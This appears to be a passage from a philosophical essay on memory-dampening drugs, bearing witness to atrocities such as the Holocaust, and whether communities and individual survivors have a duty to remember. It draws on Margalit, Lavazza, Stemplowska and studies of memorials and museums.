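He would be a poor witness, but the Council's example assumes that he draws a false conclusion from losing his horror, and he need not draw it. He took the pill after the murder, so he felt the horror at the time, and if the drug spares the content of his memory, he can remember that he felt it. (The Council itself reports that even the people who took propranolol before Cahill's slide show found the sad story extremely sad as they heard it.) He could truthfully say that he is calm about the murder now but could not stop shaking that night. People often talk about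 old griefs this way. A woman whose mother died thirty years ago can usually describe the death without crying, and she doesn't infer that it was a small matter.

The Council does have some evidence that feeling contributes something that facts alone cannot. It describes people with damage to the amygdala, who typically recall emotional experiences without feeling the emotion again and often have difficulty learning to avoid danger. But the damage affects their reactions in general, whereas the murder witness has one dulled memory and can presumably still be horrified by other murders he hears about.

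Matthew Liao and Anders Sandberg treat the truthfulness of a changed memory and the person's moral reaction to it as separate issues. A man could remember every fact about a murder and still not respond to it as a decent person would, so keeping the facts may not be enough. It is hard to say, though, how strong the right response is and how long it should last. Nobody expects a witness to be as distressed after twenty years as he was at first. If time can calm him without making him a worse witness, it is hard to see why a drug that calms him to the same degree must make him a worse one. The best answer is that he may learn something by thinking and talking about the murder over those years that he would not learn if he took a pill the same evening. This is a reason against blunting a memory very early, but a much weaker reason against treating someone who has already lived with the memory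 for years.

In *Our faithfulness to the past*, the philosopher Sue Campbell (2006) gives a fuller account of what a good memory requires. She starts from the view, now standard in psychology, that people reconstruct the past when they remember it instead of replaying a stored copy. Campbell asks what it takes to reconstruct the past well, whereas some theorists take reconstruction as a reason to distrust memory. She calls faithful recollection an "epistemological/ethical achievement". Roxana Akhbari (2015) explains in a review of Campbell's essays that a faithful memory, for Campbell, has both accuracy and integrity. Accuracy in this sense includes getting the emotions right, so the memory has to reflect how much the event matters given what the person now knows and needs.

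Integrity is a social virtue as well as a personal one. In Trakas's summary, it means grasping the emotional and social significance of an event, including its effect on other people, which helps a person understand her own responsibilities. Trakas adds that integrity also helps with the facts, because people who lived through the same event will have felt and judged it differently, and a memory that takes account of these differences represents their shared past more completely.

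By Campbell's standard the murder witness remembers badly, even though he is right about the knife and the coat. The standard does not require him to suffer, but he has to understand how much the murder mattered, and he could learn a lot about that from the victim's family. Campbell thinks of remembering as something people do with others, and she gives listeners an active part in it. The Council's witness seems to have nobody to talk to until someone asks him a question. Friends who were horrified by the murder would be unlikely to let him keep saying it wasn't so terrible.

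Campbell's standard also counts against too much feeling. A survivor who relives an assault as though it were happening again, or who is overwhelmed by guilt for something she did not cause, has emotions that misrepresent the event. Blunting these emotions might make her memory more faithful.

### When pain prevents testimony

Some survivors cannot testify because of what they feel. *Trauma, memory, testimony* describes how hard survivors of trauma find it to give an account of what happened to them, especially when ordinary language seems inadequate. "No one can describe it" is a typical remark among Holocaust survivors. The clinicians' reply to the Council implies that a drug that blunts what survivors feel might allow some of them to testify.

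The Council quotes the memory researcher Daniel Schacter, who allows that such drugs might help survivors face their memories. He also fears that they could backfire, because a person who feels less distress may never attend to the memory or look for help, and her symptoms may last longer.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a witness needs all of her pain, but nobody knows how many witnesses a drug would help. The main propranolol trials measured symptoms, and a patient can have fewer nightmares without becoming more willing to speak. Nicolaou and Mecacci, in *To whom do our Memories Belong?*, point to the opposite risk, that dampening or erasing memories could affect witness testimony and so make it harder to hold people to account.

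Dinur's collapse supports the clinicians less than it first appears to. He had already written books about Auschwitz, so trauma had not silenced him. If the trouble was that ordinary words were inadequate, a calmer man would have had the same trouble, and might have answered more of the prosecutor's questions without coming any closer to what he wanted to say.

Listeners do not always need to see or hear the speaker's distress. Margalit admires the Polish-Jewish writer Ida Fink, who describes the moments just before and just after the horror but leaves out the horror itself. Her readers have to imagine it, which can be worse than reading about it. The Council's defenders may reply that Fink could do this only because she knew exactly what she was leaving out. She probably did need that knowledge, but it is much less clear that she needed to be suffering as she wrote.

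### Three people who might be witnesses

Suppose a woman who survived a camp takes a blunting drug years later. She remembers the roll calls and the names of the women in her hut. She still thinks what the guards did was monstrous, and she visits schools because she wants children to know about it. But her hands no longer shake when she speaks. She meets Margalit's conditions because she suffered under an evil regime, was in danger, and has a moral purpose and an audience.

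The only doubt is about her sincerity, because her words are now stronger than her feelings. But she would be insincere only if she pretended to be distressed. When she says that the hunger was unbearable, she is telling the children what she felt then. Her case shows that a person can bear witness without being in pain while speaking, though she may do it less well than before. Margalit thinks a moral witness is most valuable for telling people what it felt like to be there, and if the drug has weakened her memory of how the fear felt, she will have less to tell them.

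A stronger drug could still disqualify her as a witness. If it left her so indifferent that she told the same stories to amuse people at dinner, she would be like Malaparte. If it erased her memory of the camp and she learned about it again from her old diary, she would know her own past only secondhand, as Werfel knew the Armenians'.

Binjamin Wilkomirski's case is the reverse of hers, because he had a survivor's pain but had never been in the camps. In 1995 he published *Fragments*, a memoir of his early childhood in Majdanek and Auschwitz-Birkenau. He was originally named Bruno Grosjean and came from the Swiss town of Biel, and very few people now believe his story. But Israel Gutman, a Holocaust researcher who had been in both camps, told the essayist Elena Lappin that Wilkomirski was not a fake. Gutman said that Wilkomirski had lived the story deeply in his soul, and that "The pain is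 authentic."

Margalit disagrees. On a charitable reading, Wilkomirski identified with the children of the camps so strongly that he took himself for one of them. But he had never encountered what he described, so he could not be a witness of any kind.

Margalit's argument is stronger. Gutman may be right that the pain was real, and it is remarkable that the Holocaust could affect a stranger so deeply. But readers of *Fragments* wanted to know what had happened to a particular child, and the book misled them, however sincerely Wilkomirski wrote it. The affair also shows that a listener's reaction is a poor test of whether testimony is true. Wilkomirski conveyed horror very well, and the critics were as moved as they would have been by a true account. Survivors should therefore not have to convey horror in order to be believed.

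A historian who has studied one camp for forty years, reading the guards' files and hundreds of survivors' statements, may be able to tell a survivor that his train arrived on a Tuesday, not the Thursday he remembers. She may know more about the camp than any prisoner did, but she is not a witness to it. Margalit compares a good chronicler to a seismograph, which records every tremor accurately but not what it is like to be in an earthquake.

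Margalit defends giving survivors an authority that no amount of study can earn. A critic could call this unfair and say that the moral witness brings back an "aristocracy of suffering", because modern science has taught people to look at the evidence and not at the standing of whoever offers it. Margalit replies that people can check only a tiny part of what they believe for themselves, so everyone depends on testimony and has to decide whom to trust about what.

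That is a good reason to trust survivors about what they saw and how it felt. It gives them no special authority about the day the train arrived, and if the files are clear, the historian should overrule the survivors on the date. The historian's case shows that knowledge alone doesn't make someone a witness, and that a community can learn a great deal about an atrocity from someone who was never there. But she depends on people who were there and who were at some point able and willing to speak. As Germany's defeat approached, the SS tried to kill the remaining prisoners and destroy the documents to hide what happened in the death camps. If the survivors had all forgotten before anyone recorded what they knew, she would have had only the documents the SS failed to destroy.

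## Why a community should remember atrocities

Suppose that in 1942 the police of a small German town put forty of their Jewish neighbours on a train to a death camp, and none came back. Everyone who took part is now dead. A councillor proposes that the town read out the forty names in the market square every November. Most residents like the idea, but one man asks why they have to do it. He points out that he was born in 1985 and that historians have already recorded the facts.

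The President's Council on Bioethics defended a community's obligation to remember atrocities only by asking what kind of people would want to forget them. Philosophers have offered fuller arguments for a collective duty to remember, which falls on the community as a whole and may or may not oblige each member to take part in commemorating.

### Four arguments for reading the names

The councillor's most familiar argument is that people who remember an atrocity are less likely to commit or tolerate another. People ought to help prevent atrocities, so the town ought to remember. The factual premise is the weakest, because memories also give people grievances. In the years before the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, nationalists kept reminding Serbs of the massacres Croatian fascists had carried out in the 1940s, which helped prepare people for new massacres. Margalit thinks that memory "breathes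 revenge as often as it breathes reconciliation". He doubts that revealing the truth would be enough to reconcile people, which was the hope behind South Africa's truth commission.

The councillor could argue from justice instead. The police treated forty people as though nobody would have to answer for it, and a town that keeps silent accepts that. Justice therefore requires the town to acknowledge the wrong, which it can't do if it has forgotten. The weakest premise in this argument is that the town must keep acknowledging the wrong. A man who apologises to his neighbour and pays for the damage doesn't have to apologise again every November. She might answer that a town's population changes, so after fifty years of silence hardly anyone living there has acknowledged anything.

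Some people think the dead themselves have a claim to be remembered. In *Remembering War*, the political theorist Zofia Stemplowska quotes a note that Israel Lichtenstein wrote in the Warsaw Ghetto while helping to hide an archive of Jewish life from the Germans. He asked people to remember him, his wife and their daughter, who was 20 months old and already spoke perfect Yiddish. Nahum Grzywacz, who was 18, added a scrap of paper that ended, "Remember, my name is Nahum Grzywacz." It is hard to read these requests and feel free to ignore them. Margalit explains part of their force with an image he finds in the Bible, of a double murder that destroys first the victim's body and then his name.

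The weakest premise here is that anyone can owe something to a person who no longer exists. Forgetting Lichtenstein cannot hurt him now. The usual reply is that people have interests that outlast them, which is why it is wrong to break a promise to a dying friend even though he will never find out. This reply applies better to Lichtenstein and Grzywacz, who asked to be remembered, than to the many victims who left no instructions. Still, most of those victims probably would not have wanted their murderers to succeed in wiping out their names.

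The councillor's last argument is that remembering expresses what a community values. The town reads the forty names to show that those lives mattered, and the councillor argues that forgetting them would show the opposite. This assumes that forgetting people shows contempt for them, which is doubtful. The town has forgotten nearly everyone who lived there in 1942, including many kind and admirable people, without insulting any of them. Its silence about the forty would be much stronger evidence of contempt if it already had a monument to its soldiers who died on the eastern front.

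### Why good results are not enough

One argument for remembering atrocities is that it helps prevent new ones. Blustein calls this justification consequentialist because it depends on the results of remembering, and he calls it expressivist to argue from what remembering shows about people's values. He thinks results cannot fully explain why a community should remember atrocities or why people should bear witness to them.

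The value of remembering an atrocity does not seem to lie only in its effects. Suppose a town reads out the names of forty victims, and researchers prove that the reading has no effect on how anyone there votes or behaves. The council would cancel a campaign against litter on similar evidence, but few people would think it could now drop the names as a waste of time. And if only results mattered, the town should read out invented names instead whenever a moving story about forty invented victims would make people more tolerant than the true one.

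A consequentialist can answer that the reading has other good results, such as comforting the victims' grandchildren. The reading probably does comfort them, but only because they believe their grandparents deserve it. If the council told them it was holding the ceremony purely to make them feel better, the ceremony would no longer comfort them.

But this shows only that reading the names is worthwhile. Blustein makes the stronger claim that people who neglect a duty to remember do wrong. People can express respect for the dead in many ways, and the man born in 1985 could say that he prefers to honour the forty by helping refugees. The argument from expression is strongest when combined with the argument from justice, because the police set out to show that these particular neighbours didn't count, and helping refugees, though admirable, does not contradict that.

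### Neighbours and strangers

Margalit's interest in the subject began with a newspaper story about an army colonel. When the colonel was commanding a small unit, one of his soldiers was killed by friendly fire, and in an interview years later he could not remember the soldier's name. Readers were furious. Margalit thinks they took the lapse as a sign that the colonel had not cared about the young man. He holds that remembering is part of caring, so it makes no sense to say that someone still cares about a person he has entirely forgotten.

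People do not care about everyone in this way. Margalit distinguishes thick relations, such as those with parents, friends, lovers and fellow countrymen, from thin relations, which people have with strangers because they are all human. Thick relations depend on a shared past. He calls the standards for thick relations "ethics" and the standards for thin ones "morality". He concludes that there is an ethics of memory but very little morality of memory, which means that strangers are entitled to respect but usually not to be remembered.

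Margalit makes an exception for gross crimes against humanity, especially those that attack the idea that human beings share a common humanity. His clearest example is the Nazis' crimes. He thinks everyone has a moral duty to remember such crimes, including people with no connection to the victims. He sees a practical difficulty, because humanity as a whole is not a community with shared memories, and it isn't obvious who should remember on its behalf.

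This distinction explains why people in the town have reason to remember the forty as neighbours, whereas people in Peru have reason to remember them only as victims of the Holocaust. But the police and their supporters had spent years insisting that Jews were not really fellow countrymen. If duties of memory depend on thick relations, a community could weaken its duty to its victims by first casting them out. The exception for crimes against humanity prevents this in the case of the Holocaust. It is less clear that the exception covers a colonial army shooting people in a distant village in reprisal for a theft, since this may not be on the scale that Margalit has in mind. Yet the soldiers' country seems to have more reason to remember those villagers than anyone except their descendants, even though they were strangers to it.

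### Fabre on remembering war

In *Cosmopolitan Peace*, which Stemplowska discusses, the philosopher Cécile Fabre argues that there are moral requirements to remember war. Her argument does not depend on a distinction between neighbours and strangers. She holds that remembrance has inherent value because it recognises the worth of each person who suffered, so she thinks it should be public and name the victims where possible. It also has instrumental value because the right sort of remembrance promotes a just peace. In her view, everyone should remember the world wars and genocides, which matter to all human beings. Particular nations should also remember their own wars, in a way that strengthens the bonds among citizens without excluding anyone.

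The aim of peace limits how people may remember. Fabre criticises Britain's 2014 display of ceramic poppies, which represented only the British military dead of the First World War. She thinks that people should eventually remember even committed members of the Einsatzgruppen, the Nazi killing squads, with regret instead of anger.

Stemplowska accepts much of this but thinks it needs several changes. Fabre concentrates on how victims suffered and died, whereas Lichtenstein wanted people to know how clever his daughter was. Remembering whole lives respects such wishes and recovers a tiny part of what the killers set out to destroy. Stemplowska also sees nothing wrong with feeling simple relief that the perpetrators are gone. And she thinks a university may read out only the names of its own dead, because it isn't choosing them by which side they were on and so doesn't suggest that the other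 side's victims were worth less.

Stemplowska's most important objection concerns countries that would like to forget their own crimes. Fabre could say that if every nation remembers its own dead, nobody will be left out. Stemplowska replies that some states would sooner give up commemorating their own dead than remember the people they harmed. Fabre could also say that a nation that remembers itself only as a victim is a danger to peace. That is true, but a state could learn to be wary of its own power by commemorating one or two of its massacres and ignoring the rest.

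Stemplowska therefore proposes that a state that wages an unjust war acquires a moral debt to its victims, beyond any compensation it owes, and that it can settle part of this debt by commemorating them. On this view, the soldiers' country owes remembrance to the villagers shot in reprisal for a theft because it wronged them, however distant they were.

She admits that people may doubt whether states can have moral debts, and whether it is fair to burden later generations and new immigrants with them. The man born in 1985 isn't guilty of anything, but states and towns outlive their members, and people still expect a government to repay a loan even if today's taxpayers were children when it borrowed the money. The burden is also light, since reading forty names takes a few minutes.

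### Memorial stones and the far right

If the duty to remember rested only on preventing atrocities, its strength would depend on the evidence that remembrance prevents them. Nobody can test by experiment whether remembrance prevents genocide, and Verfassungsblog's *Rethinking Remembrance* (2025) notes that people often assume, without demonstrating it, that memorials reduce violence. Researchers have instead measured votes and attitudes.

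Much of this work concerns *Stolpersteine*, or stumbling stones, small brass plaques set in the pavement outside the last homes that victims of the Nazis freely chose. Each gives a name and a few facts about the person's fate. Berlin had 8,741 by the end of 2021. *Commemorating local victims of past atrocities and far-right support over time* (Turkoglu, Ditlmann and Firestone, 2023) tested whether the stones reduced votes for the AfD, a far-right party whose leaders have made light of the Nazi period. The study matched the date and place of each new stone to the results of seven elections between 2013 and 2021. It followed the same polling areas over time, so lasting differences between neighbourhoods could not explain the results.

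After an area received its first stone or stones, the AfD's share of the vote was 0.96 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The party was getting about 10 percent, so the drop is noticeable, although in an average area of 1,312 eligible voters it comes to at most about thirteen votes. The estimate comes from 526 areas whose boundaries had stayed nearly the same, and chance alone could produce a drop that large between 5 and 10 percent of the time. When the researchers left out the 2021 elections, they could use 1,070 areas, and they found a drop of 1.30 points, which was more statistically certain.

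People who dislike the AfD might be more likely to put up memorials, which would produce the same pattern even if the stones had no effect. Turkoglu and colleagues therefore also compared areas that received stones shortly before an election with areas that received them shortly after. Families can wait up to four years for a stone, and the artist comes to Berlin only every few months, so the timing has little to do with politics. The AfD's vote share was between half a percentage point and one point lower in the areas that already had their stones. Turnout did not change, and the centre-right Christian Democrats gained.

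*Holocaust Memorials Reduce Xenophobic Voting*, by Anselm Hager and Miguel Pereira, also reports a drop in Berlin, with a larger one where the stone mentioned an execution. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both teams studied the same stones and largely the same elections. Turkoglu and colleagues do not expect similar results in countries where most of the political establishment denies past atrocities. They mention that support for a far-right party rose in Spain after the authorities removed street names honouring Franco's regime. *Contested Memories* reports that in Berlin, by contrast, the right-wing vote fell in the affected districts after a mere proposal to rename streets honouring antisemites.

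It is also unclear how the stones could change votes. Ruipérez Núñez and Sauter (2025), in *Can Monuments to Victims Increase Tolerance?*, showed some of 738 German volunteers a photograph of the stones of a Jewish family deported to Auschwitz, and the others nothing. The photograph made people angrier, sadder and much less joyful, but it hardly affected their attitudes to refugees, minorities or democracy. Right-leaning volunteers may even have become more suspicious of refugees, although only one of the relevant results was statistically significant.

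The volunteers were mostly young and liberal, and many had little room to become more tolerant. Those who saw no picture already averaged 9.5 out of 10 when asked how comfortable they would be working with a Jewish colleague. Only 14 people in the sample supported the far right, so the experiment provides little evidence about the voters who matter most to the Berlin studies. A photograph on a phone is also a poor substitute for a stone outside one's own front door. Turkoglu and colleagues suggest that residents may respond partly to seeing their neighbours polish the stones and leave flowers, which shows them what people on their street think of the Holocaust.

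However, Hoerner, Jaax and Rodon found in *The long-term impact of the location of concentration camps* that far-right parties did slightly better in places near a former camp. For western Germany in 2013, their model predicted that these parties would get 7.3 percent of the vote in a municipality 200 metres from a camp and 7 percent in one a kilometre away. They suggest that people constantly reminded of their country's guilt may tire of the reminders and welcome a party that plays it down. But the difference is tiny, and distance had no clear effect in several versions of the analysis. The Nazis also did not choose the sites at random, and political scientists still disagree about whether distance from a camp explains anything once they allow for differences between German regions.

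### An hour in a museum

Researchers can test museums more rigorously, because they can decide at random who goes. Balcells, Palanza and Voytas (2020), in *Do transitional justice museums persuade visitors?*, did this with students at a university in Santiago, where the Museum of Memory and Human Rights commemorates the victims of General Pinochet's dictatorship (1973–1990). Of 502 students who had never visited the museum, 269 turned up on the day, and only then learned whether they would spend an hour there or fill in a survey in a computer room.

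The visitors left somewhat more satisfied with democracy, by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 3, and support for military government fell by 11 percent. They were more willing to compensate victims, but also to pardon perpetrators. Right-wing students complained more often that the museum was biased, but their views moved in much the same direction as everyone else's. Only 13 percent of visitors said the information was new to them, so the museum probably affected them more by arousing emotion than by teaching facts.

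A week later the differences were in the same direction but less certain. The researchers report that some lasted six months, although by then only 131 students were still answering. The effects of a single hour were modest, but they show that a museum can change what people think about a dictatorship that ended before many of them were born.

The museum devotes a large display to the Catholic Church's help for victims, and visitors came out trusting the church more. That display is well founded, but the findings do not show that a museum must be accurate to change people's minds, and a government with a dishonest story could presumably use the same methods.

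Balcells and other colleagues later ran similar experiments elsewhere, summarised in Stanford CDDRL's *Do Transitional Justice Museums Change Minds?* (2026). Visitors to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington became more supportive of democracy and human rights and felt more empathy for Jewish people, and some of these effects lasted at least a month. Visitors to a Belfast exhibition about the Troubles, the conflict between mostly Protestant unionists and mostly Catholic nationalists, had strong emotional reactions but showed little sign of thinking differently about the other side. Balcells calls this a paradox, because the societies that most need such museums are the least likely to build them and may benefit least when they do.

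Teaching about atrocities has had mixed effects. *Never Again* (2019), a randomized study of Holocaust education in the United States, reports that high school students became more supportive of civil liberties, while middle school students became less tolerant of other religions. *Participating in a Digital History Project Mobilizes People for Symbolic Justice* (2024) reports that people in Germany who helped build a digital archive of Nazi persecution were more willing to take part in commemoration and oppose antisemitism, but their own prejudices did not decline significantly.

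On this evidence, remembrance sometimes makes people a little more tolerant or more attached to democracy, mostly where people already broadly agree about who did what to whom. That gives the councillor a reason to read the names, but it could not support a duty that binds every community, and it would be weakest in places like Belfast.

### The case for forgetting

As a boy, Margalit listened to his parents argue about what the surviving Jews should do after the war. His mother thought the only honourable role left to them was to form communities of memory, like the candles Jews light for the dead. His father answered that they were "people, not candles", and that it was horrible to live only to remember.

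The writer David Rieff makes a political case for the father's side. In *…And if there was also a duty to forget*, he accepts that people should try to remember where they can, but argues that in some times and places "more forgetting is the only safe choice". People can hope that a society will eventually be able to remember, but they cannot be sure. Memory is therefore not a categorical imperative, meaning a command that holds in all circumstances.

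After Franco died in 1975, Spanish politicians on both sides largely agreed not to reopen the crimes of the civil war and the dictatorship, and in 1977 parliament passed a broad amnesty. Many people think this helped Spain become a democracy without another war. It also harmed the victims' families, many of whom waited decades for anyone to dig up the mass graves.

Rieff is right that safety can outweigh the duty to remember. But the Spaniards who kept quiet still knew what had happened, unlike a patient whose memory has been erased. Their children could reverse the decision to stay silent because graves, documents and witnesses remained, and parliament began to do so in 2007 with a law on historical memory. Rieff's argument therefore justifies postponing ceremonies and trials much more easily than it justifies destroying the evidence.

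Tzvetan Todorov, a Bulgarian-born critic who worked in France, worried more about how people use memories than about how many they keep. In *The Abuses of Memory* he contrasted literal memory, in which a group treats its own suffering as unique and stays preoccupied with it, with exemplary memory, in which the group draws on its suffering to recognise injustice elsewhere. He admired David Rousset, a survivor of Buchenwald who in 1949 called on other former prisoners to investigate the Soviet camps. A little experimental evidence supports Todorov's worry. AICGS's *Germany’s Changing Culture of Remembrance* (2023) describes a study in which the political scientist Volha Charnysh told Poles about wrongs that other Poles had committed during the Holocaust. This made them less ethnocentric, but the effect was weaker when she also emphasised what Poles had suffered.

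The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur also worried about the idea of a duty to remember, and preferred to speak of the work of memory. He took this idea from Freud, who had noticed that some patients keep repeating a painful past in their behaviour until they do the slow work of remembering it. A duty sounds like an order, and Ricoeur doubted that anyone can order people to remember. He also feared that those who invoke the duty loudest may use it to avoid the historian's patient checking of the facts. He did not reject the duty, though, because he thought that people owe justice to others, above all to victims, and that remembering is part of that justice.

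Calling remembrance work rather than a duty makes a practical difference. A mayor can perform a duty by laying a wreath once a year and thinking no more about it. If the town has work to do, someone has to read the police files, find out what the forty people did for a living and whom they loved, and correct the list when a name turns out to be wrong. Work can also end, or at least become less pressing. Blustein allows for this when he says that the responsibility to remember has to be balanced against the need to forget, by which he means making part of the past less central to people's concerns.

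### What the town owes

These criticisms still leave a pro tanto duty to remember, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. It rests mainly on justice to the victims and on what the town's silence would mean. Prevention is a further reason where remembrance helps to achieve it. The duty is strongest for a community that committed the wrong, and it requires that community to remember truthfully, including the parts that embarrass it.

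Some parts of the duty are easier to outweigh than others. If reading the names this November would start a riot, the council may postpone it, and in a country just emerging from civil war the reading may have to wait a generation. The council would need a far stronger reason to burn the police files or to teach children that the forty had moved away, because later residents could not undo the damage, or might never learn of it.

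The man born in 1985 can therefore accept that his town ought to remember without accepting that he has to stand in the square. He may only have to pay his share of the taxes that keep the archive open and not obstruct the people who read the names.

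## From the community's duty to the individual survivor

Suppose one eight-year-old girl had come back from the death camp. She is old now, and nobody else who was on the train is alive. She has never talked about it, but she dreams about it most nights. A doctor offers her a drug, far stronger than any that exists, that would erase the memory. A neighbour tells her she mustn't take it, because the town has a duty to remember.

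The neighbour's reasoning sounds natural because "we" can mean each member of a group or the group as a whole. "We must stop at red lights" means that every driver must stop, while "we must clear the snow from the high street" means that the town must get it done, perhaps by paying two men with a plough. "We must remember" could mean either, and Margalit asks at the start of his book whether the obligation falls on the whole community or on each member. The neighbour has assumed that it falls on each member.

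*The problem of moral obligation to preserve or erase memories* (2025) sets out a strict view of this kind, on which remembering is right in itself and survivors must not use erasing technologies, harsh as that may seem. The paper adds that such a duty could be more or less demanding. It might require a survivor to make every effort to preserve her memories, only to avoid deliberately forgetting them, or only to keep the facts while the feelings fade. Under the last version, the old woman could take a blunting drug. But all these versions assume that the survivor has the duty, which is what the neighbour needs to prove.

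### What each member of a community owes

Margalit distinguishes a common memory, which many people have separately, from a shared memory, which they build by talking to one another. In December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest booed the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he soon fell from power. Margalit imagines that the secret police had saved him. Everyone in the square would have remembered the booing, but nobody would have dared to mention it, so the memory would have been common but not shared. To share a memory, people have to combine their partial views into one account, which those who were not there can then learn.

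People who share a memory can divide the work of keeping it. Archivists look after the documents, teachers explain them, and most people know only the outline. Margalit met a young man in Prague who knew vaguely that something terrible had happened in the village of Lidice, but not what, or in which war. (The Nazis massacred the men of the village after Czech resistance fighters assassinated Reinhard Heydrich, the Nazi governor.) His ignorance did little harm, because he could learn the rest from the people and institutions around him.

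Margalit compares the duty to remember with the duty to look after the sick. A community has to make sure that someone nurses the sick, who would otherwise suffer, but if everyone nursed them all day, nobody would do any other work. No particular person therefore has to do it as long as enough others will. Similarly, each member of a community is responsible for seeing "to it that the memory will be kept". She doesn't have to remember all of it herself, although she may need to remember some minimum.

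On this account, the neighbour's conclusion doesn't follow. The old woman has only the same duty as the man born in 1985, which is to help make sure that somebody keeps the memory.

But the neighbour can fairly reply that residents can leave remembering to others only if there are enough others, and nobody else was on the train. Margalit also describes a division of work over time, in which each generation relies on the one before, back to people who saw the event. Without those people, a community has only what he calls a memory of a memory. Jews share a memory of the Exodus from Egypt, for example, but that does not show that the Exodus took place. Survivors can connect a community's memory to the event itself, which no archivist can do, and this is the best reason for thinking that more of the obligation falls on them.

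This gives the old woman a reason to speak, but it doesn't obviously give her a reason to go on remembering. Once she has told people who will pass on what she said, the line of testimony goes back to someone who was there, even if she later forgets.

A survivor can't excuse herself for forgetting by saying that nobody controls what they remember. Margalit answers this excuse by saying that people expect one another to remember their promises and to take steps to do so. The excuse is even weaker for a survivor who takes a drug to erase her memories, since she would be forgetting deliberately.

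### One pill and many pills

Whether there are enough others depends partly on what they choose. Lavazza (2015), in *Erasing traumatic memories*, uses the term "composition effects" for harms like the one the Council feared from mass numbing. One of his examples is choosing the sex of a child. If one couple chooses a boy, nothing changes, but if most couples do, many of the boys will grow up unable to find wives. The parents may have chosen a son because there were few boys nearby, without knowing that other couples were doing the same.

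Lavazza thinks that society would not be harmed if one Holocaust survivor forgot, but that it would be "disastrous" if all of them did. He suggests two practical solutions. Doctors could treat only the survivors who suffer most, or, since the survivors are known by name, someone could ask enough of them to "volunteer" to keep their memories.

Giving the drug only to those who suffer most is humane to them, but it means refusing it to everyone else, which is a form of the compulsion that the Council ruled out. Selective treatment could also distort the record. If the people in most pain tend to be those who saw the worst, the community would be left with the milder accounts.

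Asking for volunteers is better. Lavazza thinks that survivors who devote part of their lives to this work are not mere instruments, because they are pursuing a noble end, and many survivors have seen it that way. In April 1945 former prisoners of Buchenwald swore to go on fighting until the last of the guilty stood before a court. Few of them would probably have asked for a pill to erase their memories. But Lavazza understandably puts "volunteer" in quotation marks. When an official telephones the people on a short list of survivors, they will find it difficult to refuse.

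### How much one survivor's choice matters

The chance that enough survivors remember what happened depends on the size of the group. Suppose historians need a certain number of first-hand witnesses to establish what happened, and each survivor has a 10 percent chance of keeping her memory, whatever the others do. If there are n survivors, the chance that exactly k of them keep their memories is C(n, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(n−k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from n.

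Of 1,000 survivors, about 100 can be expected to remember. If the historians need 50, the chance that fewer than 50 will remember is roughly three in a billion. One survivor's choice makes the difference only if exactly 49 of the other 999 keep their memories, which is even less likely, so she can take the pill without worrying about the historians.

With 40 survivors, about four will remember. Suppose the historians need at least three. The chance that nobody remembers is 1.5 percent, that only one person does is 6.6 percent, and that only two do is 14.2 percent, so the historians will fall short about 22 percent of the time. A survivor's choice is decisive if exactly two of the other 39 keep their memories. There are 741 possible pairs, so the chance of this is 741 × 0.1² × 0.9³⁷, or about 15 percent.

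| Survivors | Witnesses needed | Average number who remember | Chance of a shortfall | Chance that one survivor's choice is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | about 3 in a billion | under 2 in a billion |
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 8% | 7% |
| 40 | 3 | 4 | 22% | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% | 100% |

A group of 40 that needs two witnesses and a group of 1,000 that needs 50 require the same proportion, but the small group falls short 8 percent of the time and the large group almost never does. This is because a few people's decisions have a larger effect on the proportion in a small group.

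A 15 percent chance of being decisive is high enough to matter. One of the 40 survivors should probably hesitate to erase the memory if she merely finds it unpleasant, but the risk seems fair to take if the memory has ruined her sleep for years.

The calculation may make large groups look safer than they are, because it assumes that the survivors decide independently. They may have the same doctor, read the same newspapers and ask one another for advice. If a fashion for the pill reduced each person's chance of remembering from 10 percent to 4 percent, the group of 1,000 would fall short more than nine times out of ten. Historians also don't need an exact number of witnesses, since 49 good ones are nearly as useful as 50. Each survivor who forgets is then a small but certain loss to them, rather than a tiny chance of a large loss.

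The 40 survivors can also talk to one another instead of guessing what the others will do. If three of them agree to keep their memories, the other 37 are free to forget. The calculation is therefore a good argument for asking who is willing to remember before anyone takes the pill, but a much weaker one for telling all 40 to refuse it. The town should do the asking, since it has the duty to remember and the survivors are the ones having nightmares. If nobody volunteered, the town could propose drawing lots, but it would then be asking people it had helped to put on the train to risk having to keep their memories.

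### The forgetting pill in an unjust society

Lavazza doubts that composition effects would often be strong enough to justify limiting people's choices, so he imagines a case in which they would be. In a strongly patriarchal society, men beat or sexually abuse most women. The women usually keep quiet out of fear and shame, and people shun those who complain. Occasionally a woman suffers so much that nothing seems worse than carrying on, and she rebels. Rebellion sometimes provokes more violence, but it is also one way mistreated groups have won recognition.

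Then a pill that erases the memory of the abuse becomes available, and the women freely take it. Each feels better for a time, but hardly anyone still protests, and the men may become more violent because the women no longer seem to suffer much. The women's choices have together made their situation worse, even though each woman did what looked best for her.

Lavazza argues that giving the women another option, the pill, is not necessarily an improvement, just as it might not be to offer to cut off the limbs of a person in chronic pain. He also answers the objection that women living under such oppression do not choose freely. He replies that they can intuitively count as capable of deciding for themselves, and that the problem is the combined effect of many reasonable decisions. He suggests that the men lose something too, because they will never know what it is like to live with women as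 equals, but he admits that this argument depends on values not everyone holds.

The example is in one way more persuasive than that of the Holocaust survivors, because the abuse is still going on. The women need their memories to protect themselves, and if many of them forgot, they would suffer most of the harm themselves.

But it doesn't show that any one woman ought to refuse the pill. If all her neighbours take it and she doesn't, she will be in pain and the men will be no less violent. Refusing, like going on strike, achieves little unless many people do it together. If enough women agreed to refuse, each might owe it to the others not to back out. Until then, a woman who takes the pill is hardly letting anyone down.

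The men could end the abuse at any time, so telling a beaten woman that she should stay in pain because her pain may one day lead to reform makes her bear the burden of stopping a wrong that other people are committing. Lavazza says that almost nobody can predict the combined effect of everyone's choices, and he concludes that avoiding the bad result may require central coordination, which itself restricts people's autonomy. In his imaginary society, the men would presumably control that coordination.

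### The last survivor of a massacre

The old woman is the only survivor and one witness is needed, so she cannot leave remembering to others. Her choice is certain to decide whether there is a witness, which makes the neighbour's argument strongest in her case.

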